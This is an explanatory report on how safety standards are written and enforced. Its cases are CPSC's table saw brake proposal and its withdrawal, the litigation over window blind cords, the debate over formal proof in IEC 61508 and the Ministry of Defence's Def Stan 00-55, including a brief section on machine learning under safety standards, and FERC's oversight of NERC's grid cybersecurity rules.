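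SawStop blamed the opposition on collusion and sued the leading manufacturers, alleging that they had conspired to boycott the brake and corrupt UL's process. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that SawStop had not plausibly alleged a conspiracy over the standard (Justia, *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker*, 2015). In 2018 the same court ruled that SawStop had filed its surviving claims too late, so the courts never decided whether a boycott had taken place (Justia, *SD3 II, LLC v. Black & Decker*, 2018).

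### Why the modular guard mattered in law

Under the 1981 deference rule, CPSC can regulate only if it finds that the voluntary standard does not adequately reduce the risk or that substantial compliance is unlikely. It must also find that the benefits of its rule bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, and that the rule is the least burdensome one that would adequately reduce the risk.

The Power Tool Institute says that every table saw sold to American consumers meets UL's standard. If so, CPSC could require the brake only by showing that the modular guard did not adequately reduce injuries. An effective guard would therefore also protect manufacturers from a federal brake requirement.

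### Do modular guards prevent injuries?

CPSC's main evidence is a national injury estimate drawn from about 100 hospital emergency departments. CPSC's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) estimates 29,500 to 34,600 blade injuries a year from 2010 to 2021, with an average of about 30,600. Staff found no significant linear trend in the number of injuries (*p* = 0.44) or in the rate per saw in use (*p* = 0.86). Saws with modular guards were replacing older ones throughout those years, so CPSC concluded that the guards had not reduced injuries.

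A modest improvement might not show up in these figures. Each annual estimate has a margin of error of about 5,000 to 7,000 injuries. Hospital records rarely show what kind of guard a saw had, and CPSC did not adjust for changes in how much people used their saws. Old saws also last a long time, about 10 years for a bench saw and 24 for a heavy cabinet saw.

The result also depends on the starting year. Blade injuries averaged about 34,000 a year from 2004 to 2009 and 30,000 from 2010 to 2015, a fall of 12%, but CPSC tested the whole period and found no discernible change. The Power Tool Institute compares 2002–2006 with 2016–2021, finds a fall of 9.3%, and attributes it to the guards.

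CPSC staff's special study of 2017 injuries suggests the opposite of the agency's trend. Staff estimated 26,500 blade injuries that year and collected details of the saws involved. Only 12.2% of the injuries happened on saws with modular guards. Product Safety Letter's *Table Saws Reanalysis Could Put Need for NPR into Question* (2019) reports that these saws made up 57.4% of saws in use. The study estimated that the risk of injury was 7.19 times as high on a saw with the older guard as on one with a modular guard.

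Staff did not know the guard type in 19.6% of the cases. Even if all of those saws had modular guards, the older design would still have nearly three times the injury rate. But the study covered only one year, and the number of saws in use is an estimate. People who buy new saws may also be more careful than people who keep old ones.

The two findings are hard to reconcile. If modular guards cut the risk sevenfold and were on 57% of saws by 2017, injuries should have fallen by about half, other things being equal. *Table Saw Update 2019* (Pollitzer and Kim, 2019), a staff report to the commissioners, called the data conflicting, said staff could not explain the mismatch, and recommended a new injury study and a survey of saw users.

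A guard protects users only when it is on the saw. In a CPSC survey of 200 owners of saws with modular guards, 59% said they left the guard off at least sometimes, though the owners had volunteered and may not be typical. CPSC also found that injured users with modular guards had removed them about as often as those with older guards. But this finding is weak evidence of how often uninjured users leave their guards on.

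The institute's own comparison of accident reports found that modular guards reduced the injury rate by a factor of 3.5, but it used reports to manufacturers, which miss nearly all injuries. The institute's members recorded 25 blade injuries on bench saws in six years, while CPSC estimates almost 30,000 a year. The institute takes that gap as a sign that CPSC's number is wrong, but most people who cut their fingers go to a doctor and don't write to the manufacturer. The most likely reading of all this evidence is that modular guards help, but by much less than a factor of seven, and that tens of thousands of injuries a year remain.

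### The 2023 proposal and its withdrawal

In 2017 the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to propose limiting the depth of cut to 3.5 mm when a test probe approaches the blade at one metre per second. This is UL's 4 mm limit minus half a millimetre for the outer layer of skin, which the probe lacks. The revised proposal, published in November 2023 after a 3 to 1 vote, allowed manufacturers three years to comply.

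CPSC estimated that the 2023 rule would prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, including those treated outside emergency departments, and yield net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. It put the total cost of the injuries at $3.97 billion a year. Pain and suffering, which CPSC values from jury awards, made up 69% of that. Amputations were 9% of the injuries but 55% of the cost.

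CPSC estimated that injuries cost an average of $3,503 over the life of a bench saw, and that a brake would prevent 90% of that cost, or $3,153. The expected price increase was $285 to $700. But the $3,503 is an average over all saws in use, including old ones, and new saws already come with a modular guard. By the special study's figures, a saw with that guard has about a quarter of the average risk, which would reduce the brake's benefit to roughly $830. The brake might still be worth its price, but only narrowly after the cost of cartridges. The Power Tool Institute cites an outside review that estimated the rule would cause a net loss of $388 million a year.

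CPSC never finished the rule. In August 2025 its acting chairman, Peter Feldman, announced that it would withdraw several proposals, and it formally withdrew the table saw rule on 29 September (Federal Register, 2025). In the announcement, CPSC (2025) quoted Feldman's objection to rules that "diminish consumer choice" or give foreign competitors an unfair advantage. A German company, TTS Tooltechnic Systems, had owned SawStop since 2017. CPSC did not say in the announcement that modular guards had solved the problem. UL's standard remains the fallback, and a future commission that wanted to require the brake would have to start with a new proposal.

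### Window blind cords

Makers of window blinds faced the same agency under the same law, and their standard became stricter. Children can strangle themselves in the cords that raise and lower blinds, and CPSC counted at least 209 deaths and near misses among children aged eight or under from 2009 to 2021. The Window Covering Manufacturers Association (WCMA) adopted a voluntary standard in 1996 and publishes its revisions through ANSI. The 2018 edition required ready-made blinds to have no cords, only inaccessible cords, or a short cord. The rule did not cover custom blinds, which account for 44% of units sold and a larger share of revenue.

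The D.C. Circuit's *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023), a federal appeals court's opinion, gives the order of events:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | WCMA presents stricter rules for custom blinds. On 7 January CPSC proposes to hold custom blinds to the limits for ready-made ones |
| 15 August 2022 | WCMA approves its revised standard |
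| 28 November 2022 | CPSC issues its final rule, to take effect on 30 May 2023 |
| 23 December 2022 | ANSI publishes WCMA's revised standard, to take effect in June 2024 |
| 12 September 2023 | The court strikes down CPSC's rule, which it had already suspended |

WCMA's new standard banned free-hanging cords on custom blinds, but it was weaker than CPSC wanted. It still allowed a continuous loop of cord if a device fixed to the wall held the loop tight, and CPSC pointed out that a customer could leave the device unattached. It also let some retractable systems expose up to 36 inches of cord, while CPSC's rule would have allowed no accessible cord longer than eight inches.

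CPSC lost in court because of how it made the rule. It had not disclosed the incident reports behind its injury estimates, and it had estimated the cost for custom blinds from the prices of ready-made ones. It had given firms only 180 days to comply, relying on one manufacturer's statement despite 401 industry comments and its own staff's advice. But the court upheld CPSC's finding that the industry standard did not adequately reduce the risk.

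The timing suggests that the threat of a rule caused much of the tightening. Custom blinds had kept their cords through more than 25 years of voluntary standards, and WCMA moved to restrict them at the same time as CPSC. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Canada brought in a rule against hazardous cords on all blinds in 2022 (CPSC, 2022), and any firm selling in both countries would have had to redesign anyway. The partial result resembles that of the ten-member committee under an uncertain threat, which moved towards the regulator's level without reaching it.

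Blind makers also had an easier choice than saw makers. They already sold cordless products, and they could offer changes such as cord shrouds that went beyond the old standard but cost less than complying with CPSC's rule. Once UL's panel had adopted the modular guard, it had no similar intermediate option, and the next step depended on a competitor's patents. WCMA kept its stricter standard after the court struck down the federal rule, so the threat of regulation seems to have had a lasting effect even though the rule never became law.

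## Functional safety: must safety-critical software be proved correct?

UL could test a saw brake in moments by pushing a probe into a spinning blade, but no test of train-control software is as conclusive, because its dangerous failures are supposed to be thousands of years apart. Some computer scientists have therefore argued since the 1980s that safety standards should require a mathematical proof that such software is correct. The UK Ministry of Defence (MoD) adopted that rule in 1991 and later dropped it. The IEC committee responsible for the main civilian standard has recommended proof but never required it.

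Functional safety is the part of a system's safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. In a boiler, it includes a sensor and a program that open a valve when the pressure gets too high, but not thick walls, although they also make the boiler safer. The main standard, IEC 61508, dates from 1998, and its current second edition is IEC (2010). It covers most industries apart from aviation and medical equipment, and committees in fields such as railways have based their own standards on it.

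### Safety integrity levels

Engineers applying IEC 61508 work out how often a dangerous event would happen without protection and how often is acceptable. They then add a safety function to reduce the first rate to the second. If a pressure vessel would burst once every ten years without protection, and the regulator accepts one burst in 20,000 years, the shutdown system may fail in at most one emergency out of 2,000.

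The standard sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. A function that works continuously, such as a train's speed control, has a limit on dangerous failures per hour. A function that acts only in emergencies, such as the pressure vessel's shutdown system, has a limit on its chance of failing each time it is needed. That system must meet SIL 3. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the standard's bands, shown below. The last column is a calculation explained after the table.

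| Level | Continuous function: dangerous failures per hour | Emergency function: chance of failure each time | Failure-free testing needed for the continuous limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 53 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 525 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 5,250 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 52,500 years |

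### Why testing falls short

If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for *T* hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda T}$. A tester who wants 99% confidence that the true rate is below λ has to run the program for so long that one failing at exactly that rate would have only a 1% chance of getting through:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.01 \quad\text{so}\quad T = \frac{\ln 100}{\lambda} \approx \frac{4.6}{\lambda}$$

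For a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour, the most lenient end of SIL 4, *T* is about 4.6 × 10⁸ hours, or some 52,500 years. The standard's table of test hours uses the strict end of each band, so its figures are ten times as high.

Testers can divide the hours among many copies of the program, but even ten thousand copies would need a little over five years. If any copy fails, or if the developer changes the program, the count starts again. Emergency functions are easier to test, since about 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure would support the one-in-10,000 limit, and a good test rig might be able to run that many.

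Daniels and Tudor, two British software safety consultants, think even these figures are too generous, because the formula assumes the chance of failure is the same every time. They give the example of a program with a counter that can't go above 65,535. It works 65,535 times and fails on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it had been started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. Running a million copies for an hour each would not catch either mistake.

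Other specialists defend the use of statistics. A program always fails in the same circumstances, they say, but nobody knows when those circumstances will arise, so its failures are random in practice. IEC's committee accepted this argument, and the committee that wrote the aviation software standard, DO-178C, rejected it. Both sides agree that testing can't demonstrate the highest levels of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, found that the reliability people want from the most critical software is often near or beyond the limit of what anyone can demonstrate.

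### What a proof can show

Formal methods use mathematics and logic to specify and check software. An engineer writes the requirement in an unambiguous notation, then proves that the design meets the requirement and that the program matches the design. The last step is to show that the compiler, which translates the program into processor instructions, has not introduced an error.

The counter shows the advantage of proof. Proving that the program never fails would require showing that the counter can't go past 65,535. The attempt would fail at the counter's line of code on the first day, without anyone running the program.

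A proof shows only that the software matches the written requirement, so it won't reveal a hazard the engineers overlooked. Jones and Thomas, both strong supporters of formal methods, mention numerous machine-checked proofs that turned out not to capture what the user had meant (*The development and deployment of formal methods in the UK*, 2020).

### The Ministry of Defence requires proof

The MoD started writing its own standard, Def Stan 00-55, before the IEC began work on a civilian one. In April 1989 a Labour MP asked why the ministry had not waited. The defence minister Tim Sainsbury answered that it preferred international standards, but that no adequate one existed for safety-related software in defence equipment (Hansard, *HC Deb 28 April 1989 vol 151 cc683-4W*).

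According to Jones and Thomas, the draft published in May 1989 required formal specification and formal verification of all safety-critical software, and several defence companies tried to persuade the MoD to withdraw it. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) describes the standard as a forum for the hopes and fears of the whole British safety software field. Much of the argument was about money. Barroca and McDermid, in *Formal Methods*, report that opponents considered the techniques useless or too expensive for most purposes, while advocates supposedly promised a complete solution. They suggest that each camp exaggerated the other's claims.

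The companies had practical reasons to complain. Few programmers could read the notations, and there were almost no software tools to help them. The extra work also came at the start of a project, before a manager had any code to look at.

The Ministry of Defence (MoD) went ahead with an interim standard requiring formal methods on 5 April 1991. A committee would have needed the agreement of the firms that had to comply, but the MoD was a customer and could write the requirement into its contracts. It did this for SHOLIS, a system that helps helicopters land on ships. The MoD's *Def Stan 00-55* (1997) replaced the interim version on 1 August 1997. It kept the requirement and used examples from SHOLIS to show how to meet it.

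On 29 April 2005 the MoD declared the standard obsolete. A companion standard, 00-56, was to cover software as well. *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* (Hamilton, 2005) describes the revised 00-56 as a goal-based standard, which set the aim and left the method to the supplier. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, explains that a later issue required the supplier to present a structured argument, backed by several kinds of evidence, that the system was safe for its purpose.

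This freedom caused its own problems. Jolliffe (2014), in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55*, recalls that several attempts to write the expected guidance on software did not succeed. The obsolete 00-55 was still one of the most downloaded defence standards. The Ministry of Defence wanted clarity and consistency in its purchases, so it decided to bring the standard back. Parsons (2014), in *Interim Def Stan 00-55 Issue 3*, announced an August 2014 workshop on the new version. The ministry's first issue under the new title, *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems*, is dated December 2014, and further issues followed in 2016 and 2021.

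The revived standard, Issue 3, did not restore the old rule but recommended civilian standards, including IEC 61508 and DO-178. A buyer with the power to demand proof had therefore demanded it for 14 years, then turned to standards written by industry committees. The change fits the policy Sainsbury described in 1989, since an international standard existed by 2005. It may also reflect the price of buying software under rules that few other customers used, though Jolliffe does not mention price.

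### What proof cost and what it found

Jones and Thomas describe several large projects. Jones helped develop one of the main notations, and Thomas founded Praxis, a company that sold this kind of work. They have a stake in the subject, but they are frank about the failures.

The most expensive case was Sizewell B, the first British nuclear reactor with a programmable main protection system. The American firm Westinghouse had written about 100,000 lines of code without a formal specification. The nuclear regulator wanted the code formally verified, so analysts had to translate the existing specification into mathematics by hand. The work lasted from January 1989 to 1993, occupied more than 80 people at its peak and cost £7 million. The plant's owner concluded that most of the cost came from adding the mathematics after the code was written.

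IBM engineers worked with Oxford University from the early 1980s on CICS, a program that banks and shops used to process transactions. They wrote formal specifications, and found fewer mistakes overall and a larger share of them early. The project won a Queen's Award in 1992. When some of the participants met again in 2011, they found that IBM hardly used the method any more. They thought this was because its supporters had moved to other jobs and less sympathetic managers had taken over.

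Praxis used formal methods to build an information system for London's air traffic controllers. While writing the specification during the bid, Praxis found more than 100 questions to ask the customer. It was then confident enough to promise to repair major faults for free for five years. The system failed so rarely that the customer later asked Praxis to teach its staff again how to restart it. But two outside researchers who examined the code and records concluded, with many reservations, only that formal methods can contribute to very reliable software.

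SHOLIS is the most relevant project because the MoD's rule applied to it. Its developers reported in 2000 that proving properties of the specification found faults more efficiently than any phase of testing. Praxis did the work and had an interest in the result, as it did in its other projects. The closest to a controlled comparison was a 1996 study in which two teams specified the same security component, one formally and one informally. Jones and Thomas read its results as further support for doing more of the thinking early.

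This evidence favours using formal methods from the start on small or medium-sized critical systems. It is too limited to show how many accidents a compulsory rule would have prevented, or what it would have cost companies with untrained staff. Not all the resistance came from doubts about whether the methods worked. Thomas attended a meeting at NATS, the air traffic company, where someone objected to giving the regulator formal proofs for a new system, for fear that it would always expect evidence that strong.

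### IEC 61508 recommends proof

IEC's committee asks developers to claim a "systematic capability" from 1 to 4 by using the techniques in the standard's tables, not by measuring how often their software fails. The tables grade each technique for each SIL as "recommended", "highly recommended" or "not recommended", and formal methods are highly recommended at SIL 4. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique should explain why and get the assessor's agreement. Most of the requirements concern process, and one engineer counted almost 60 documents that a developer must produce.

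Jones and Thomas say that major European companies have "repeatedly frustrated" attempts to make formal methods compulsory at SIL 4. They name no companies and cite no ballots. But one would expect this outcome from the voting rules, because the existing edition stands if a revision fails, and opponents of compulsory proof could accept that edition indefinitely.

Some of the best arguments against a compulsory rule come from Peter Bernard Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University who has served on the German committee for the standard and wants it to be stricter. They complicate the simplest criticism, that the committee gave in to its least willing members. In *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, Ladkin (2011) points out that nobody has reliably shown that following a given process produces better software. What matters is how well people do the work. He also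 shows how little it means to have "used formal methods". If a company asks a summer intern to prove that its design meets the requirements, and she hands in the proof as coursework, the company has arguably used formal methods. So has a company that draws ambiguous diagrams and turns them into code with a commercial tool. In a later chapter, *The Use of Formal Methods*, Ladkin adds that the term covers a class of techniques, so it could not have a standard the way a specific technique can.

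A clause worded "use formal methods at SIL 4" would therefore have been easy to satisfy without making the software safer, so the committee had good reason not to adopt that wording.

The thin evidence does not justify the rest of the tables. Ladkin (2013), in *IEC 61508 Weaknesses and Anomalies*, argues that the methods known to produce good software are good practice at every level, so grading them by SIL is misleading. He also argues that the numerical limits apply to software, because a function that depends on a program can't fail less often than the program does. In his view, the best current methods can show only that software meets the SIL 1 figure. Claiming more would require showing that the program is perfect, which is feasible only for simple programs.

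Ladkin's 2011 paper also proposes something better than a general duty to use formal methods. Developers would have to write a rigorous requirements specification and have it checked for contradictions. They would have to demonstrate that the design meets the specification, the program meets the design and the compiled code matches the program. They would also have to show that run-time errors, such as dividing by zero or storing a number too big for the memory allotted to it, can't contribute to a dangerous failure. An assessor can check whether each demonstration exists and is correct. The proposal doesn't depend on evidence that a process improves software in general, because each requirement concerns the particular program being assessed.

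IEC (2024) has since conceded part of this point. Its technical specification on mathematical techniques states that the methods recommended in the 2010 edition do not rule out run-time failures, and that current techniques can rule out many kinds. The specification is built around "assurance points", each consisting of two items, such as a design and a program, and a provable property of the pair. It also adopts the phrase "executable source code level", which appears in Ladkin's 2011 proposals. Those ideas therefore reached an official text, though not a full standard. The specification gives developers a clearer list of what they could prove, but they still have no general obligation to prove it.

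### Who writes the standard

Thomas (2018) thinks the trouble lies in the committee. In a mailing-list post in *Collected stopgap measures*, he called IEC 61508 decent for the 1980s but now "illogical, unscientific, and irredeemable". In his view, industry dominates standards work because few others can afford to take part, and although it standardises plugs well, it is bad at putting the public first. He wants independent experts to write safety standards and leave companies to decide whether to follow them.

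Ladkin (2019), in *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, estimates the cost of participating in standards work. Travel to the international meetings costs about £6,000 a year, and the German committees cost another €2,000 or so. The meetings also take up about a month of an engineer's time, which Ladkin values at €15,000. The total is about €23,000 a year, or roughly €100,000 over the four or five years that a new edition is supposed to take.

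Ladkin's remedy is peer review. Three senior scientists would each spend a day on the finished draft, at a total cost of about €6,000. Their reviews would be public so that companies could not quietly influence them. Companies might spend less on getting their preferred wording into a draft if they expected reviewers to catch it.

Andrew Banks, an engineer who took part in the same discussion, replied that anyone can join the national panel that follows an IEC committee, and that national bodies comment and vote on the drafts. Ladkin answered from personal experience that this does not ensure that sound criticism reaches the drafting committee or that the committee acts on it. Both are right about the rules, which let a committee answer a comment without accepting it.

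Peer review would have trouble with the hardest questions because the scientists disagree too. Referees who shared Daniels and Tudor's view of software statistics would have rejected the standard's annex on test hours, while those who shared Ladkin's would have asked for improvements. Peer review would be better at catching plain errors and clauses that serve one company's interests.

The MoD has already tried something like Thomas's proposal. Its standard required proof and did not need industry's consent. But Thomas's experts could only challenge companies to follow their standard, whereas the MoD's lasted as long as it did because the MoD could enforce it through contracts.

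Another study found causes of delay that would remain even if companies did not dominate. For *Viewpoints on Improving the Standards Making Process*, Emmet and Bloomfield interviewed and observed members of a European committee that wrote guidelines on safety-related computer systems. A member might accept a text at a meeting, then have second thoughts after consulting an employer. The researchers concluded that the difficulty of reaching consensus held up standards more than paperwork did. They also suspected that email would speed up the paperwork but make agreement harder.

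### The third edition

The third edition of IEC 61508 has been even slower. National committees received a first full draft in 2022, and Ladkin (2022) predicted in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published* that some of it would make people "very unhappy". The IEC put the software part to a committee vote from 21 February to 16 May 2025 (IEC, 2025). The final vote closed on 13 November 2026, and the IEC still listed the text as in development afterwards (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date, almost 17 years after the second edition.

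IEC's list of changes includes clearer requirements on formal methods in every phase of software development, with a reference to the 2024 specification, which is more than the tables provided before. But clarifying a recommendation does not make it mandatory, and the list does not mention making proof compulsory at SIL 4.

The new edition also extends the rules for reusing existing software to the two highest levels. This could matter more than the changes on formal methods, because a company that can rely on a program's record elsewhere may not need to prove anything about it. Daniels and Tudor describe strong lobbying to accept software with a long service history in critical systems, even if it was not developed to a safety standard. IEC has also rewritten the annex that contains the table of test hours.

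The critics may have won one of their disputes. The 2010 edition requires engineers to consider malicious attacks when they analyse hazards. Ladkin reported in 2019 that some committee members wanted to delete this requirement and that large companies insisted on keeping security separate from safety. Banks had some sympathy with them, since many security standards already existed, and preferred the approach of the car industry's standard, which requires engineers to consider security but goes no deeper. According to its scope, the third edition still has binding requirements on malicious action in the hazard analysis phase, but none in later phases, for which it refers readers to security standards. This is close to what Banks wanted but falls short of Ladkin's proposal that developers should also document which vulnerabilities they considered and how well the system resists them.

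### Machine learning

Unlike a conventional program, which has a written design, a machine-learning model gets its behaviour from examples. Nobody can state mathematically what every image of a pedestrian looks like, so there is no complete requirement to prove a pedestrian-detection model against.

The tables in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 have one relevant line, which recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. None of the ten changes that IEC lists for the new software part concerns machine learning. The "data driven systems" mentioned in one of them are programs that engineers configure with tables of settings.

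Other committees have covered the subject in separate documents that carry less force. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, is a technical report with no requirements. It sorts AI technologies into those that engineers can develop and check under existing safety standards, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. It also distinguishes between AI that carries out a safety function and AI that works alongside one.

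This distinction gives manufacturers a way around the problem. Suppose a factory robot uses a trained model to pick up parts. If an ordinary light barrier cuts the power whenever somebody comes within reach, the barrier is the safety function. Engineers can then apply IEC 61508 to the barrier and need to prove very little about the model. This works if there is a simple safe state, such as standing still. It helps much less with a car on a motorway, where stopping suddenly may be dangerous and the model itself has to recognise the hazard.

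ISO/IEC TS 22440, the follow-up, is meant to supply actual requirements. It is a joint project of the AI committee and the committee responsible for IEC 61508. For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024. Manufacturers that follow it define safety requirements for each AI component, control the quality of their training and test data, and assemble an argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification does not set an error rate that a pedestrian detector must achieve. A publicly available specification like this one is easier to approve than a full standard because it needs only a simple majority.

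Manufacturers have no specification to prove a model against, so they rely on statistics again, but they can collect more operating hours than railway engineers could. A carmaker with 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, collects three million hours a month. A month without dangerous failures would give 99% confidence that the model meets the SIL 1 limit, but not the SIL 2 limit. However, each retrained model is a new program, so the count of hours starts again.

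## Power grid cybersecurity: industry-written rules that a regulator can send back

American power companies draft and vote on their own cybersecurity rules through a consensus process. A federal regulator reviews the rules and can send them back for being too weak, which nobody could do with IEC 61508. The rules it approves are legally binding.

### Who writes and who approves

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. No attacker caused it, but it helped persuade Congress that voluntary reliability rules were not enough. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, which gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) authority over mandatory cybersecurity standards. FERC then certified the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit that the industry had founded in the 1960s,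 to develop the standards.

Under Section 215 (U.S. Code, 2014), FERC must return a proposed standard to NERC if it disapproves of it. FERC can also order NERC to submit a standard that "addresses a specific matter", but it can't write the text itself.

When FERC finds a standard too weak, it usually approves it anyway and orders NERC to improve it. In 2007 it approved 83 of NERC's first 107 reliability standards and ordered changes to 56 of those 83, according to its *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), or Order 706. Order 706 likewise approved the first mandatory cybersecurity standards and ordered changes to them. An advisory body for the western states had asked FERC to return the standards with general guidance so that the industry could work out the changes itself, but returning them would have left companies with no mandatory cybersecurity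 rules while they drafted new ones.

### How the industry votes

Voters belong to ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large customers and government bodies. Each segment has equal weight regardless of size, except that a segment with fewer than ten votes loses a tenth of its weight for each vote short of ten. A standard passes if at least 75% of the people who signed up for the ballot respond and two-thirds of the weighted vote is in favour.

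The weighting can change a result considerably. In one of the invented examples in NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), 346 voters approve a standard and 116 reject it, which is 75% support. The weighted figure is 69%, because generators vote 10 to 7 against. Those ten no votes lower the weighted figure further than 40 no votes from the much larger group of transmission owners do.

NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) states that no single interest category can defeat a proposal. That is true of any one segment, but a large utility can vote in several if it owns power lines, runs power stations, trades electricity and sells it to homes. The Tennessee Valley Authority and Southern Company vote in all four of those segments. In another of NERC's examples, small segments lose so much weight that these four hold 49% of the total. The standard would then fail if 69% of the voters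 in each of the four voted no, even with everyone else in favour. ANSI's usual limit of a third of the seats for each interest gives little protection when one industry fills several categories.

Voters could therefore have defeated FERC's orders by rejecting every draft. In March 2010 FERC directed NERC to propose changes to its rules for developing standards, and it refused to reconsider in its *Order Denying Rehearing, Denying Clarification, Denying Reconsideration* (2010). Under what is now Section 321 of NERC's rules, if voters reject a standard that FERC has ordered, NERC's board can call another ballot with a 60% threshold. If that fails, the board can send FERC a draft anyway, so voters can delay the standard but can't be sure of stopping it. The board invoked the rule in August 2024, after failed ballots on a standard for solar, wind and battery plants.

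### The "lowest common denominator" test

In Order 672, issued in February 2006, FERC explained how it would judge NERC's proposals. If the "least effective North American practice" does not adequately protect the grid, a standard must not simply be a compromise based on it, which FERC called the lowest common denominator. NERC's *FERC's Criteria for Approving Reliability Standards (from Order 672)* reproduces the passage.

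A standard must be adequate, but FERC did not demand best practice. A standard that copied the weakest company's practice could pass if that practice were good enough. NERC may consider cost and company size, but it may not accept "less than excellence in operating system reliability" just to save companies reasonable expenses. FERC also wanted an objective way to tell whether a company had complied.

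Critics of standards committees usually use "lowest common denominator" to mean whatever the least willing members will accept, but FERC meant the weakest practice already in use among companies. A rule could require more than the weakest company already does, but only as much as that company would accept. Such a rule would also fail FERC's test if it left the grid poorly protected.

FERC also refused to presume that a standard was good enough because it came from an ANSI-certified process. FERC gives weight to NERC's technical expertise but doesn't have to accept NERC's conclusions. CPSC, by contrast, must defer to an adequate voluntary standard that most companies follow.

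### "Reasonable business judgment"

NERC's first cybersecurity standard was voluntary and quick to write. According to ERCOT (2008), the Texas grid operator, drafting began in March 2003, the industry approved the text in June, and the board adopted it on 13 August, the day before the blackout. The eight critical infrastructure protection (CIP) standards that replaced it took much longer. The industry approved them in March 2006, and FERC ruled on them in January 2008 in Order 706.

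Companies were to interpret and apply each of the eight standards using "reasonable business judgment". NERC explained in its guidance that courts generally read this phrase as a reason not to overrule a company except in extreme circumstances. Courts had developed the idea to protect company directors whose decisions turned out badly. Under the CIP standards, a utility could have skipped an expensive control and defended the choice as sensible for its business.

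FERC objected that an attack on one company can affect the whole grid, so a company's own interests shouldn't determine how much protection it needs. Many companies replied that they had never meant the phrase to bring in corporate law. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, said it gave companies flexibility in how to comply, not in whether to comply. Tampa Electric feared having to buy costly controls that added no security. Others worried about liability for mistakes made in good faith.

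NERC agreed to drop the phrase, as did some of the companies' own representatives. The association of rural electric cooperatives said the phrase would give companies so much leeway that they could in essence exempt themselves. FERC told those who objected that the standards were already general enough to leave companies a choice of methods, and that companies could still consider cost. It disagreed with Tampa Electric, saying the company had not explained how dropping the phrase would lead to such spending. FERC also let NERC propose replacement wording, as long as it set an objective standard.

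Order 706 also required NERC to remove exceptions that let a company simply accept a risk, and to set conditions for claiming that a requirement was technically infeasible. FERC wanted outsiders to review each company's list of critical assets, because the standards protected only equipment connected with assets on that list. In April 2009 Michael Assante, NERC's chief security officer, wrote to the industry that only 29% of generation owners and operators had identified even one critical asset.

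A second version of the standards, without "reasonable business judgment", took effect in April 2010, four years after the industry approved the phrase and more than two years after FERC ordered its removal. The larger changes took longer, and in 2012 FERC gave NERC until 31 March 2013 to file standards that fully complied with Order 706. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the new standards, known as Version 5, in November 2013. Version 5 replaced the companies' own lists with fixed criteria that sort control systems into high, medium and low impact.

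Seventeen requirements in Version 5 also contained a new escape clause, under which companies had to act in a way that would "identify, assess, and correct" failures. An auditor could not easily tell whether a company that kept finding and fixing the same failure had broken the rule. FERC approved Version 5 but, in the same order, directed NERC to remove the phrase. A year later one of the revised standards passed with 95.35% of the weighted vote, according to NERC's *Ballot Results* (2014). The industry had now twice written flexibility into its rules and given up the wording after FERC objected.

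### Supply chain security

In Order 829, issued in July 2016, FERC gave NERC a year to write a standard on the risk that suppliers' hardware, software or services could let attackers into the grid. The standard had to cover whether software was genuine, suppliers' remote access, the planning of new systems, and purchasing. Commissioner Cheryl LaFleur dissented because she thought FERC should have asked for comments on the details first.

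NERC filed the main standard, CIP-013-1, in September 2017. It mostly requires companies to have a plan for assessing suppliers, including procedures for learning about security incidents and known weaknesses in their products. The standard does not cover the terms of the purchase contract or whether the supplier keeps to them. A utility could ask a supplier to disclose weaknesses, be refused, buy the product anyway and still comply.

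The explanation is partly legal. FERC noted in Order 672 that a reliability standard can bind only the users, owners and operators of the grid, so neither NERC nor FERC could regulate the suppliers directly. A rule banning purchases from uncooperative suppliers might also have left utilities with nobody to buy from.

The industry's draft also left out the systems that control electronic access to protected networks. FERC approved the draft in Order 850 in October 2018 but ordered NERC to add those systems. The original standard took effect in October 2020 and the expanded version in October 2022, more than six years after Order 829.

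The government can also act on suppliers without an industry ballot. In August 2026 the President declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment for the high-voltage grid. *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* (2026), from the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, says the order also covers software and suppliers' remote access.

### Monitoring inside the network

The CIP standards focused on keeping attackers out. Companies had to put a protected boundary, the electronic security perimeter, around their most important control systems and check the traffic that crossed it. An intruder who got through with a stolen password or a tampered software update could move from machine to machine unseen. Internal network monitoring records the traffic between those machines and flags departures from the normal pattern.

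In January 2023, FERC told NERC in Order 887 to require internal network security monitoring for all high-impact systems and for medium-impact systems that outside networks can reach. FERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring* (2023) set a deadline of July 2024, 15 months after the order took effect.

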